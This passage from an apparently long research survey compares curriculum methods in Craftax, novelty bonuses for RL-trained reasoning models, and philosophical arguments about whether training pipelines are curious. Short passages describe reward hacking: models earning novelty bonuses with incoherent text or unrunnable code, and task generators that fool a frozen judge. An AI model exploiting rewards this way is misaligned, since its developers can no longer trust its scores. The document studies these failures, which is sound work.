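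Another 10 percent of the choices go to goals that the agent almost never achieves but seems ready for. If the model always names the same two goals as signs of readiness, and the agent achieves them 80 and 40 percent of the time, the readiness score is 0.6. The last 10 percent are uniformly random, which protects against wrong forecasts.

This explains the results for single targets, where the method based on progress alone had no progress to measure. In the best run for collecting 64 pieces of wood, the agent practised smaller amounts while success at 64 was still zero, then moved to the target as the smaller amounts became reliable. The success rate for reaching the Dungeon, the first underground level, was 2 percent with progress alone and 44 percent with the forecasts. For defeating a skeleton, both methods ended at about the same success rate, but the agent with the forecasts got there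 sooner. Agents that practised only the target had no success on any of the four targets in the final test.

The transfer forecasts accounted for most of the improvement, and readiness helped less consistently. Some of the benefit remained when the researchers randomly swapped the goal labels in the transfer forecasts. In the successful runs, the scrambled forecasts still gave high value to a useful stepping stone, such as a wooden pickaxe for the furnace. Results varied widely across the five runs per method, so chance may explain some of the difference. A curriculum that concentrates on a few related goals may also do well even when the reasons for choosing them are poor.

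When all 256 goals were equally important, the forecasts gave an ordinary agent a small advantage early in training and almost none by the end. Both methods' agents achieved about 94 percent of the goals that either one achieved. An agent that could use its behaviour on one goal as a subroutine for another benefited more, with an average success rate of 31.3 percent with the forecasts and 25.5 percent with progress alone. Knowing which skills lead to which others seems to help most when the agent can reuse those skills directly.

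### Craftax with and without a language model

DiCode, a system by Mitsides and colleagues, has Qwen3, an open model with 235 billion parameters, write new Craftax levels as programs. Each program specifies a starting situation, some of the rules and a goal. The system picks an earlier level that the agent solves at least half the time, favouring high values of p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. It then gives Qwen3 that level's description and the agent's current success rates. In one case, the earlier level gave the agent workstations and materials at hand for making iron armour, and Qwen3 wrote a successor without them.

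Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, also published in October, tried to do the same job with written rules and no language model. Their program starts from 147 practice units, most of which aim at one of the game's 67 achievements. It ranks most of them by

p(1−p) × sum of [ reward × (1 − success rate in the ordinary game) ]

where the sum runs over the unit's target and every achievement that depends on it. The researchers supplied the dependencies from the game's recipes, floors and rules. The formula does by hand what Pappalardo and colleagues used Gemini for, which is to value a task partly by what it makes possible.

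"Harvesting" means that the program records the agent's equipment, materials and floor at the end of earlier training sessions, then starts new practice episodes from similar positions in newly generated worlds. For some units it also makes the game easier, then restores the normal rules as the agent succeeds. The "anchor" is the ordinary game, which nominally makes up a fifth of the practice.

Both teams trained the same type of agent for about 2 billion steps and measured its average return, the total reward per episode in the ordinary game, out of a possible 226:

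| Source | Curriculum | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Mitsides and colleagues | None | 41.6 |
| | Language model writes levels (235 billion parameters) | 48.6 |
| | The same, 80 billion parameters | 45.9 |
| | The same, 30 billion parameters | 44.4 |
| | 235 billion, chooses goals but not starting situations or rules | 42.8 |
| | 235 billion, no information about the agent or earlier level | 41.1 |
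| Zhu and colleagues | None | 41.9 |
| | Anchor-and-Harvest, main three runs | 46.7 |
| | Anchor-and-Harvest, three further runs | 46.1 |

The rules match the 80-billion-parameter language model and score about 2 points below the largest model. Zhu and colleagues warn that the two studies used different software versions and test procedures, though the agents without a curriculum scored almost the same in both. Their collaborator's reproduction of DiCode averaged 48.8 over three runs, compared with 46.8 for the rules in the same kind of test. The DiCode runs had a standard deviation of 2.1, so three runs are too few to establish a 2-point lead.

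In a variation of DiCode where the language model had no information about the agent, its levels were no better than ordinary practice, so general knowledge of the game was not enough. Choosing goals alone added about 1 point of the 7-point gain, and building helpful starting situations added most of the rest. Larger models did better, which suggests that the quality of their reasoning or knowledge mattered.

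Anchor-and-Harvest's gains are also hard to attribute. Removing the harvested progress lowered the return only to 46.4, fixing the difficulty lowered it to 46.1, and doing both lowered it to 45.1, with large differences between runs. Zhu and colleagues did not compare their ranking formula with random choice among the same assisted starting points, so the assistance may account for much of the gain. The method's rules also apply only to Craftax, whereas a language model could in principle supply similar knowledge for a game nobody has analysed.

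Correct knowledge can also hurt a curriculum that applies it too strictly. In an earlier experiment, Zhu and colleagues ran DiCode with a 14-billion-parameter language model and added rules that admitted a goal only after the agent had reached a 30 percent success rate on each of its prerequisites. The agent never reached 30 percent on entering the mines, so the rules excluded 27 later achievements from direct practice. When the researchers randomly rewired 79 of the 94 dependencies, the average return rose from 44.6 to 47.0. They caution that some of these comparisons also changed other settings, but the scrambled labels in the Gemini experiment kept part of their benefit too.

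### Predicting interest and having it

These results suggest that the language models mostly supplied knowledge about tasks, such as which ones repeat each other and which ones prepare an agent for others. This knowledge is useful and overlaps with what people find interesting, but people are also interested in things that don't prepare them for anything else. To test whether a model has learned what interests people, researchers would need people to rate varied tasks that nobody had already sorted. They could also compare what people and models choose to do in the same setting, as some have done with an alchemy game.

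OMNI instructs the model to judge what people would typically find interesting, which requires only knowledge about people. A model could predict people's ratings of interest perfectly without being interested in anything itself, just as a parent can predict which dinosaur book a child will want while finding all of them dull.

GPT-3, GPT-4, Qwen3 and Gemini judged tasks for a separate agent and did not learn from its practice. Gemini had finished its part before the practice began. The agent learned from tasks that were selected for it, and its reward for completing a task did not depend on how interesting the judge found that task. The AIBO robot's program, by contrast, computed progress from the robot's own predictions and used it to choose the robot's next action. METIS comes closer to this, because the model in training rates its own practice problems, but it does so on instruction and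 estimates only how much its results will vary.

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once another system optimises against it, so a task generator trained to satisfy a frozen judge might learn to write tasks that merely sound interesting. They suggest correcting the judge with regular feedback from people, much as developers use human ratings to train chatbots.

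## Do novelty bonuses make a reasoning model seek knowledge or only varied output?

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives. Suppose a model solves an equation by factoring in 60 percent of its attempts and by a graphical argument in 10 percent, and fails in the other 30 percent. Both methods earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.7, so every success has an advantage of 0.3. But the model uses factoring six times as often, so the average update strengthens it about six times as much. In many groups of 8 attempts, the graphical argument never appears, so the update can't reinforce it. Over many updates the model drifts toward factoring alone. Once it stops failing, every advantage is zero, so the reward does nothing to restore the graphical argument.

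This loss shows up in pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, but not in average accuracy. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. Between steps 120 and 260, its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 40.5 to 41.0 percent, while its pass@k fell from 65.8 to 61.6 percent. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries. On a benchmark it had not trained for, its accuracy when it always chose the most probable next word rose from 69.0 to 74.7 percent. Its pass@16 fell from 94.6 to 82.9 percent, so many solutions it could once find had become hard for it to find.

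A common remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many possible next words. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, point out that this bonus is the same whichever word the model picks, so it can't single out a confident mistake. With a novelty bonus, the training program instead scores how unusual each response is and adds that score to the response's reward or advantage, so a rare approach gains probability faster than its frequency alone would allow.

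### Diversity and uncertainty

"Unusual" can refer to either output diversity or epistemic novelty-seeking. Output diversity means giving answers that differ from earlier ones. Epistemic novelty-seeking means acting to reduce one's own epistemic uncertainty, the part that more evidence would remove.

A model can vary its output without seeking knowledge, and seeking knowledge doesn't always require variety. A model that can reliably solve quadratic equations in three ways gets a diversity bonus for rotating among them, although it learns nothing by doing so. Someone who doubts a thermometer, however, may reduce their uncertainty by taking the same reading twice. A system that seeks knowledge would also stop watching the flips of a fair coin, as the curious robots stopped watching the noisy television.

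Four recent methods use five different signals between them. They run from plain diversity to something close to uncertainty.

### Distance from earlier correct answers

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, measure diversity directly. A small, separate language model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each problem, the program stores the embeddings of the model's six most recent correct responses and compares a new response with these and with the others in its group:

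bonus = 1 − (highest similarity to any of them), if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

The similarities were between 0 and 1 in practice, so the bonus is too. The program adds the bonus to the advantage after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Adding it earlier would change the group's mean and spread and so distort the reward for correctness.

This lets GRPO learn from problems that the model always solves, because the bonus still favours the less common solutions. When every attempt at a problem fails, ExTra instead restarts later attempts from a partial solution that the model wrote with little uncertainty about the next word.

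On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the bonus alone raised average pass@16 across six mathematics benchmarks from 66.4 to 70.6 percent. The restarts alone lowered it to 65.2, and the two together raised it to 73.2. On a second model of similar size, the full method raised it less, from 77.2 to 79.8.

Hu and colleagues also kept the restarts but replaced the embeddings with other signals. Pass@16 was 67.9 percent when they rewarded responses to which the model assigned low probability and 68.2 percent when they rewarded unusual four-word sequences, compared with 73.2 percent for embeddings. This suggests that differences in meaning matter more than differences in wording, though they tested only one small model and did not repeat the runs. Computing the embeddings added about 200 seconds to each training step.

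This bonus rewards a second correct proof of something the model has already proved, because it does not depend on what the model is unsure of.

### The model's surprise at its own words

Dai and colleagues call their method Curiosity-Driven Exploration, or CDE. It has two bonuses, which they tested mainly in separate runs. The first is the model's surprise at its own response, the average of −log π over the words it wrote, where π is the probability it had given to each. A word with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, and a word with a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.3. The reward becomes

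reward = r + ω × min( |r|/κ , α × surprise )

where r is the ordinary reward and α sets the scale of the bonus. The fixed number κ caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward, and the weight ω falls during training.

The bonus gives the highest rewards to correct answers that surprise the model and the largest penalties to wrong answers it is confident in. Under plain GRPO, the model was at first less surprised by its correct answers than by its wrong ones, but this gap closed during training, so its confidence no longer indicated whether it was right. As a side effect, the bonus preserved the gap.

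Still, this signal is close to a plain measure of diversity. The average of −log π over a model's own responses is the entropy of its output. Apart from the cap and the division by length, the bonus therefore works much like an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many responses. A familiar argument would score well if its phrasing were odd enough to be improbable.

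The cap also limits the bonus less than it appears to, because the formula adds the bonus before GRPO normalises the rewards. If all eight attempts fail and their bonuses differ slightly, dividing by the standard deviation scales the rewards to unit variance, however small the differences were. GRPO would then reinforce the most surprising wrong answers as strongly as it reinforces correct answers elsewhere.

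The results depended on the schedule for ω. With a constant weight, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 48.2 percent, the same as for plain GRPO. Two gradual reductions gave 48.7 and 49.7 percent. Using a strong bonus and then switching it off abruptly gave the best score, 50.6 percent, so the model in that version had no reward for surprise during the last part of training.

### Prediction error against a random network

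Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Navigate the Unknown*, borrow a technique from game-playing agents. Their method, IMAGINE, uses two tiny networks with the same structure. One has random parameters that never change, and the other learns to predict the first one's output for each response the model writes. That output has no meaning, but it is a fixed function of the text, so the predictor becomes accurate on the kinds of response it has been trained on often. A large prediction error therefore marks an unfamiliar response.

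The usual way to apply this to a language model is to score the text after every word. Gao and colleagues report that this severely degraded performance, though they give no figures. They do explain why. Five responses to one question, between 253 and 701 words long, produced 2,434 partial texts. Most were short, since every response passes through the short lengths and only a few reach the long ones. The predictor therefore sees too few long texts, which biases the bonus toward long responses whatever they contain. Scoring also becomes expensive. IMAGINE instead scores each complete response once:

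bonus = 0.5 × (error − smallest error in the batch) / (largest − smallest error) × 40/(40 + n)

where n grows as training proceeds, so the bonus shrinks. Only wrong answers receive it, and the program adds it after computing the advantages.

Suppose one attempt in a group of five succeeds. Each failure then has an advantage of −0.5, but early in training the novelty bonus can add up to 0.5 to the advantage of the most unusual failure in the batch, enough to cancel its penalty. If all five fail, the unusual failures get a positive advantage, and GRPO makes them more likely. The bonus is meant to move a model stuck on a hard problem away from its usual wrong approach and eventually to a right one.

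The gains fit that hope, since they were largest on the hardest puzzles, where most attempts fail. Accuracy rose from 38.7 to 47.4 percent on Countdown with four numbers, but only from 80.8 to 82.5 percent on grade-school problems. The paper's headline gain of 22 percent on the 2024 AIME comes from solving 11 of 30 problems instead of 9.

IMAGINE measures how familiar an answer is relative to all of training, which is somewhat closer to measuring uncertainty than comparing the answer with a few stored ones. But the formula rescales the predictor's errors within each batch, so the most unusual wrong answer gets the full bonus even if the predictor has become accurate on everything. Only the schedule reduces this bonus. Gao and colleagues also found that the predictor's error fell more slowly with the bonus than without it, and they take this as evidence of more diverse responses. Since the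 bonus rewards that same error, the result is weak evidence about whether the model tried different strategies.

### Counting with coin flips

Zhang and colleagues start from uncertainty and derive a bonus from it. In general, an agent can be unsure of an action's value because it doesn't know what reward will follow or because it doesn't know what situation the action will lead to. When a model writes a solution to a self-contained mathematics problem, the second kind of uncertainty disappears. The next situation is the text so far plus the new word. This simplifies a known result, the uncertainty Bellman equation, to

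uncertainty now ≤ uncertainty about the reward here + expected uncertainty at the next word

so the program can add up the reward uncertainty along the response. An average of N observations has a variance proportional to 1/N. The remaining task is therefore to estimate how often the model has been in a similar situation before.

Exact counts are useless, because a model almost never writes the same long text twice. Dai and colleagues had tried sorting embeddings of responses into cells and counting the visits to each cell, but most responses fell into the same few cells. Zhang and colleagues' method, MERCI, uses a trick with coin flips:

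1. Each time the model reaches a situation, the program flips 20 coins and records each as 1 or −1.
2. A second copy of the language model, with a small added network, learns to predict the flips from the text.
3. The flips are random, so the best prediction is the average of all the flips recorded for that situation. After one visit, the average is 1 or −1 and its square is 1. After four visits, its square is 1/4 on average, and after N visits it is 1/N.
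4. The squared prediction is therefore an estimate of 1/N. Because the network generalises, similar texts share their counts.

MERCI's bonus is the square root of the sum of the words' variances. For 100 words with a variance of 1 each, that is 10, whereas adding the square roots word by word would give 100 and reward length. The program then divides the bonus by the response's length and compares the eight responses in a group. Responses with above-average bonuses have their advantage raised by at most half its original size, so a correct answer can go from 1 to 1.5 and a wrong one from −1 to −0.5. If every attempt in a group fails, the advantages stay at zero, so MERCI gives no help in the cases where IMAGINE helps most.

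On the database queries, MERCI raised pass@16 from 82.9 to 85.6 percent. The model had scored 94.6 percent before reinforcement learning, so the bonus recovered about a quarter of the drop.

The derivation is about uncertainty, but a count can be a poor measure of it. A model that has never solved an equation in French during training may be sure the algebra is right, and the count will still be near zero. Comparing answers within each group also discards the total amount of uncertainty, so the most unusual of eight routine answers can still earn a bonus.

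### Disagreement about the outcome

CDE's second bonus comes closest to epistemic uncertainty. It uses PPO's second network, which predicts the final reward from a partial response. Dai and colleagues give that network several output layers and train each one on its own random sample of the data. The layers' predictions differ more when the model has seen fewer similar attempts. The bonus is the standard deviation of these predictions, capped in proportion to the size of the advantage.

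If a problem's outcome were a coin flip, every head would eventually predict one half, so the bonus would vanish. As expected of a measure of uncertainty, the disagreement between heads fell during training and was smaller for training questions than for contest problems and graduate-level science questions that the model had not trained on.

The average score rose from 46.5 percent with ordinary PPO to 48.6 percent with 16 heads. Two heads gave almost no gain. The method also averages the heads to estimate the advantage better, which could help by itself, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of the bonus. Training every head on all the data worked about as well as training each on a random half, although the argument for the bonus relies on the heads having seen different samples.

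The table gives the accuracy of single attempts, in percent. The tests and models differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other.

| Signal | Model and algorithm | Test | Without → with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings (ExTra, no restarts) | Qwen3 1.7B, GRPO | Six mathematics benchmarks | 47.1 → 51.1 |
| Surprise at own words (CDE) | Qwen3 4B, GRPO | Four mathematics benchmarks | 48.2 → 50.6 |
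| Error against a random network (IMAGINE) | Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO | Countdown, four numbers | 38.7 → 47.4 |
| Coin-flip counts (MERCI) | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, GRPO | Six mathematics benchmarks | 40.5 → 42.2 |
| Disagreement among 16 heads (CDE) | Qwen3 4B, PPO | Four mathematics benchmarks | 46.5 → 48.6 |

Of these results, only IMAGINE's include the spread over repeated runs, about 5 points on Countdown. The other gains are between 1.7 and 4 points. Accuracy did not visibly increase as the bonuses shifted from rewarding diversity toward rewarding uncertainty.

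### When nonsense scores as novel

A model can raise most of these scores by writing badly, because strange text is rare. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), makes this criticism of bonuses based on the probability of individual words. Incoherent output can inflate such bonuses, which confuse unusual wording with real exploration.

MERCI's counts had the same problem. Before reinforcement learning began, Zhang and colleagues looked at which passages the coin-flip network rated as most novel. Some contained unusual lines of reasoning or specialised terms. Others were Python code with its supposed output, in a task where the model had no way to run Python. They therefore filter the bonus in three stages:

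1. In the mathematics runs, only the 30 percent of words with the highest scores in each response count.
2. Among those, only words in an unbroken run of high scores count, so an isolated odd word earns nothing.
3. The program removes the bonus from material unrelated to the problem, such as repetition, needless code and rare characters.

Without the third stage, MERCI did worse than plain GRPO, with an average accuracy of 38.9 percent against 40.5 and a pass@k of 63.8 against 65.8. The method's gain therefore depends on a rule that people wrote after seeing what the network rewarded. The rule picks out the novelty worth having, which the count alone can't do, and Zhang and colleagues note that it has to vary from task to task.

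The other methods use simpler protection against nonsense. ExTra gives nothing for a wrong answer, which rules out most nonsense but also means that an informative failure earns no reward. IMAGINE gives its bonus only to failures, so it has to keep the bonus small. ExTra is also sensitive to the size of its bonus. Multiplying it by five lowered average accuracy to 41.6 percent, below the 47.1 percent of plain GRPO.

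Yang and colleagues consider scores for whole responses more meaningful than scores for single words, but leave open whether counts and prediction errors "reliably capture meaningful novelty" in reasoning. They found no study that compares the methods on a shared benchmark. They also warn that a model can write many solutions that look different but all follow the same strategy.

According to the survey, the INTUITOR method trains a model using only its confidence in its own answers, with no check on correctness, and DACE rewards confidence on easy problems and penalises it on hard ones. If rewarding confidence and rewarding surprise can both improve accuracy, then a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that a model has benefited from novelty.

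### The argument that sampling is not curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that researchers should stop using the word "curiosity" for systems like these. Schmidhuber, who in 1991 proposed rewarding improvement in prediction, is a co-author. The paper argues from definitions and the published designs of existing systems rather than from new experiments.

Its starting point is that a trained language model is a fixed function from the text it has read to the probabilities of the next word. Sampling more randomly, making many attempts and keeping the best, searching through a tree of partial solutions and retrieving documents all change what the model reads or how a program samples from it. The function stays the same. Amayuelas and colleagues call this interaction-level exploration. They contrast it with model-level adaptation, in which a system's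 predictions about its environment improve because of what it has observed. Curiosity in the tradition of the curious robots needs the second kind, and they break it down into four requirements:

1. The system predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. Predictions about its own output don't count.
2. Those predictions improve during the episode, because of what the system observes in it.
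3. The system chooses actions partly by where it expects its predictions to improve.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left the model's context window, the limited stretch of text it can read at once.

A fifth requirement applies only to open-ended curiosity, in which the system also decides for itself what to investigate.

Their example compares two agents studying a new material. The first generates many hypotheses by random sampling, tests them in arbitrary order and adds each failure to its notes. The second keeps a few competing hypotheses and predicts the result of every possible experiment under each one. It runs the experiment that would best tell the hypotheses apart, then revises them and plans the next experiment. Both agents produce varied actions, but only the second chooses its actions in order to learn.

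The requirements don't include changing the language model's parameters. The paper counts *WorldLLM* as meeting the first four. Its system writes hypotheses about its environment in plain language and revises them after each observation. Intrinsic rewards computed from those hypotheses guide its actions. Rewarding prediction error worked best there, and rewarding learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

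Amayuelas and colleagues use CDE as an example of the wrong prediction target, because its bonus measures the model's surprise at its own words. Their criticism fits that half of CDE, as well as ExTra, which makes no predictions, and arguably IMAGINE and MERCI, whose networks predict random numbers that carry no information about the world. But it doesn't mention CDE's value heads, which predict the checking program's verdict, a response from outside the model to something the model did. Disagreement among the heads is uncertainty about that response, so they come much closer to the first requirement.

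The paper also answers objections to its argument. One objection is that a model's predictions improve as it reads more, because it adapts to its context without changing its parameters. The paper accepts that this can meet the first two requirements, but argues that such a model doesn't choose actions to improve its predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the text leaves its context window. Another objection is that agents with tools already interact with an environment. The paper replies that interaction isn't enough, and cites a study in which language-model agents discovered useful information and then failed to act on it.

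The third objection, which matters most for novelty bonuses, is that reinforcement learning already provides the required adaptation because it changes the model's parameters. The paper replies that this change comes too late, because the model is updated after an episode and the update can't affect what the model does within it. On this view, no training bonus makes a model curious by itself, however well it measures uncertainty. Training could still produce a model that learns and experiments within an episode, and the paper names meta-reinforcement learning, which trains models to do that, as a closer approach.

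When the relevant computation is hidden inside a network, the authors say that nobody has demonstrated curiosity but that it may be present. They propose behavioural tests for such cases. To test the third requirement, a researcher offers the system actions of similar value for its task and checks whether it prefers the more informative one. The preference should disappear when the researcher removes the intrinsic signal.

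### When every fact is in the prompt

The best reply to this argument comes from the observation behind MERCI that a mathematics problem contains everything the model needs, so there is no outside environment to explore. The model doesn't know which line of reasoning works, and it can find out only by trying some and having a checker grade them. For such tasks, varied attempts may be the only form of exploration, so a method that produces more of them would help the model explore.

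The reply is more convincing for problems the model can't yet solve than for those it already solves. If eight attempts repeat the same mistake, the seven repeats yield almost no information, and IMAGINE's bonus for unfamiliar failures pushes the model toward attempts that could yield more. ExTra rewards the model for finding another correct solution to a problem it already solves, which adds no information about the answer. This variety can still be useful, since it raises the chance that one of several later attempts succeeds on a different problem.

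The reply also depends on the checker, the program that marks which attempts worked during training. A user's question usually comes without one, so a model that writes eight different solutions can compare them but gets no feedback on which ones work.

It doesn't extend to tasks in which the missing fact lies outside the prompt. An agent repairing unfamiliar software may need to run a command to find out which version of a library it has, and varied reasoning alone won't supply the answer. The four methods were tested on mathematics problems, number puzzles and database queries, which are scored on a final answer and don't let the model look anything up. To find out whether a bonus teaches a model to seek knowledge, researchers could write questions that each lack one necessary fact, provide a tool that can retrieve it, and compare how often models trained with and without the bonus retrieve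 the fact before answering.

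## Is the training pipeline a curious system like the curious robots?

Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), the program that ran the AIBO robot on its play mat, sent the robot wherever its predictions were improving fastest. Oudeyer and colleagues describe IAC as a drive "in the same sense" as the drives for food and warmth. Just as hunger keeps an animal's energy supply up, IAC keeps learning progress as high as it can. This definition depends on what a system does, not on what it feels, so a program that trains a language model could in principle meet it too.

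The table compares IAC with methods from the earlier sections. In OMNI the learner is a small game-playing network rather than a language model.

| Method | What the signal tracks | What computes it | What picks the activity | How the program uses the signal | Does the pull fade with mastery? | Range of activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAC | Change: the fall in prediction error | The robot's own program | The same program | Internal reward that ranks possible actions | Yes | Any movement the body allows |
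| LILO | Present state: p(1−p) | Training program | Training program | Filter on problems | Yes | Fixed dataset |
| PAC | Both: size of the advantage, adjusted for recent progress | Training program | Training program | Sampling weight | Yes | Fixed categories |
| MAGELLAN | Change: the gap between two predictions of success | A second copy of the agent's language model | A fixed rule applied to the predictions | Sampling weight | Yes | Fixed list of goals |
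| Absolute Zero | Present state: the solver's failure rate | Training program | The model, when asked for a task | Reward | Yes, for each task | Any valid program, in three task types |
| OMNI | Change: absolute progress, plus a judgment of interest | Training program and a separate language model | Training program | Sampling weight | Yes | Fixed list, or tasks written by GPT-4 |
| Novelty bonuses | Mostly how unfamiliar an answer is | Training program, often with an extra network | Training program picks the problem, the model writes the answer | Reward | Not always | Fixed problems, open answers |

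### What carries over

Of the curious robots' traits, the loss of interest in mastered activities carries over best to language-model training. A mastered activity yields no more progress, so it stops attracting the robot, and a mastered problem likewise drops out of LILO's batches. A bonus such as ExTra's is an exception, because it keeps rewarding unusual correct answers to problems the model always solves. Progress signals and learnability scores still differ when the model has stalled halfway to mastering a problem, since only the learnability score keeps favoring that problem.

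Only MAGELLAN, OMNI and, in part, PAC measure change, and they measure it in task success, so they are closer to the robot that learned to move a ball with a toy crane than to the AIBO. The AIBO's internal reward turned negative when its errors rose, so it moved away from activities at which it was getting worse. PAC also gives a lower score to a category in which the learner is getting worse, whereas MAGELLAN and OMNI send the learner back to a skill it is losing.

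Oudeyer and colleagues first framed IAC's problem as reinforcement learning, in which the robot would learn which actions lead to the most progress in the long run. In the simplified version used for the experiments, the program estimated the progress each candidate action would bring at the next step and ranked the actions by these estimates, much as a sampling weight ranks problems. This "reward" did not train the robot to seek progress. Absolute Zero and the novelty bonuses go further, because their rewards change the model's parameters and make it more likely to write whatever earns them.

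The novelty bonuses have a different weakness, which Ady, Shariff and colleagues call reactivity in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022). A learner can be rewarded for reaching something new only after it has done so, and by then the thing is no longer new. The bonus makes the model more likely to write similar answers again, which is an indirect way to get it to look for new ones. IAC avoided part of this problem because it estimated how much progress to expect from an action before the robot took it.

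The AIBO's program had no preset list of activities and worked out the kinds of activity from experience. Oudeyer points out that a standard bandit chooses among options fixed in advance, while the learning-progress robots build new options as they go. PAC's bandit always chooses among the same three or nine categories. MAGELLAN learns which of its 25,000 goals are similar, but it cannot add new ones.

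Absolute Zero comes closest to an open range. In Oudeyer's account, a robot that sets itself a goal thereby defines a reward function, which scores how well it achieved that goal. Absolute Zero's proposer similarly writes a program and an input, which determine the right answers once Python has run them. The crane robot ignored the engineer's goal while it practised, and the proposer likewise earns nothing for progress on the mathematics and coding benchmarks that the researchers use afterwards.

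No method in the table has all of IAC's features. MAGELLAN uses learning progress to choose goals, but only from a fixed set. Absolute Zero writes its own tasks but doesn't measure learning progress. SOAR has a teacher model write questions and rewards it for its student's measured improvement, but the teacher and student are separate copies of the model.

### Which part of the robot was curious?

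In the robot, too, IAC's predictors learned what would happen when the robot bit or bashed something, while other parts of the program picked the next action.

Oudeyer calls the monitoring part a metacognitive module. Its "meta-model" continuously estimates how much progress to expect from the lower-level model of the world. Desvaux and colleagues describe this type of curious system as two loops. The low-level loop interacts with the environment and learns from it, and the high-level loop tracks progress, computes rewards and selects what to try next.

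Language-model training with a selector has the same layout. The model attempts problems and learns from them, while a program measures the results and picks the next problems. The pipeline is everything that runs during training, including the model, the selector, the checking program and the store of problems. If the AIBO could be curious even though its predictors chose nothing, then so could a pipeline whose language model chooses nothing. On this view, a system is curious because the loop as a whole directs learning toward whatever the learner is getting better at.

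LILO's selector and the robot's progress drive can both be removed without stopping learning. Deleting LILO's selector leaves ordinary GRPO, and in the simulated test, a robot that acted at random still learned, only more slowly. The robot's modules were arguably more tightly joined, though. Oudeyer and colleagues described them separately to make the explanation easier, but write that they are "not easily separable" in an efficient implementation. The AIBO's knowledge and self-monitoring also grew together, region by region.

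Reinforcement learning theory also leaves open where the agent ends. Traditional descriptions place the critic that gives out rewards outside the agent, but the equations are the same if it is inside. Oudeyer and colleagues cite a standard textbook for the view that the critic can just as well be part of the agent, and they interpret IAC this way.

### The extended-mind argument

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a thinking system can extend beyond the head. Under their parity principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call the same process thinking when it happens inside the head.

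Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down facts in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because it does for him what memory does for Inga. They attach conditions, including that Otto always has the notebook available, can use it easily and trusts it automatically.

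If a language model worked out inside its own network which problems it could solve about half the time, and then practiced them, we would call this self-monitoring. LILO does the same computation in a separate program, and under the parity principle the location shouldn't matter. The model and the program also influence each other, as Otto and his notebook do. The model's attempts determine the scores, which determine the problems it practices, and that practice changes the model.

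The analogy between Otto's notebook and LILO's selector is weakest in how each is used. Otto opens the notebook because he wants to see the museum, whereas LILO's model never consults the selector or receives a score. Clark and Chalmers start with a person who has desires and argue that some of his beliefs are stored outside his head. Calling the pipeline curious in the same way would require arguing that the desire itself is stored outside the model, in a program the model can't access.

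In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work, Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the extended-mind argument, arguing that being coupled to a process doesn't make something part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms and switches the heating on and off, but the bending happens only in the strip. In their view, a process is cognitive partly because its contents have meaning of their own, while marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on it.

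LILO's selector fails this test, because a score of 0.25 means "worth practising" only because researchers gave it that meaning. The AIBO's lists of errors fail it too, since engineers decided that a falling error should attract the robot. A test this strict rules out minds in both systems, so it doesn't show that the pipeline is less curious than the robot.

Defenders of the extended mind can also reply that their argument depends on the role a process plays, not on connection alone. This reply makes a stronger case for some pipelines than for others. In IAC, the monitoring module directed the robot toward progress, and MAGELLAN's predictor and rule do the same for its agent. LILO's selector directs practice toward medium difficulty, which often leads to progress but isn't the same thing.

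### Good exercises and curious pupils

A simpler objection is that a school doesn't make its pupils curious by setting well-chosen exercises. A pupil can do them all well and never read anything outside school. This is a good reason not to conclude from a successful curriculum that a language model is curious. The objection is weaker against the claim that the pipeline has a drive, because that claim doesn't imply that the model has one.

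The comparison with a school does show a real difference in what the exercises are for. Oudeyer and colleagues observe that infants mostly do things for their own sake, and that it is very hard to interest them in a toy an adult has picked if other things are within reach. Their robot received no reward for biting or bashing a toy. In LILO and PAC, the model is rewarded for correct answers to problems that people chose, and the selector is there to raise accuracy. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), which introduced LILO, evaluates the method by final performance and the number of training steps, and mentions agents that extend human knowledge on their own only as a future direction.

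Curiosity can serve a purpose that the learner isn't pursuing. Oudeyer argues that it may have evolved because it helps animals find food and solve other problems they could not solve by searching directly, but an infant who explores a drawer isn't trying to find food. The LILO and PAC pipelines, in contrast, train the model to produce correct answers and select learnable problems as a means to that end. Absolute Zero's proposer is more like the infant, because its reward depends on how difficult its tasks are for the solver and not on any outside test.

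Engineers also discard the selector when training ends. This limits how long the pipeline could have a drive but doesn't show that it never had one, just as an adult who has lost interest in everything may have been a curious child. So the system with the supposed drive is not the model that people later use, and whether that model keeps any of the drive is a separate question.

The objection that the criterion belongs to the engineers also applies to the robots. The LILO researchers chose p(1−p), and Oudeyer and colleagues chose learning progress and how heavily to smooth it. Infants didn't choose what interests them either. The origin of a criterion therefore can't by itself settle whether the system has a drive.

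### Who controls the learning?

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, offer a test that sets aside where the criterion came from. They write about self-improving agents, systems built on language models that acquire new abilities with little supervision. By metacognitive learning they mean learning that a higher-level process plans, monitors and adjusts. It has three components:

- Knowledge covers the learner's abilities, the demands of the tasks and the available ways of learning.
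- Planning decides what to learn and how.
- Evaluation checks whether the plan is working and changes later plans.

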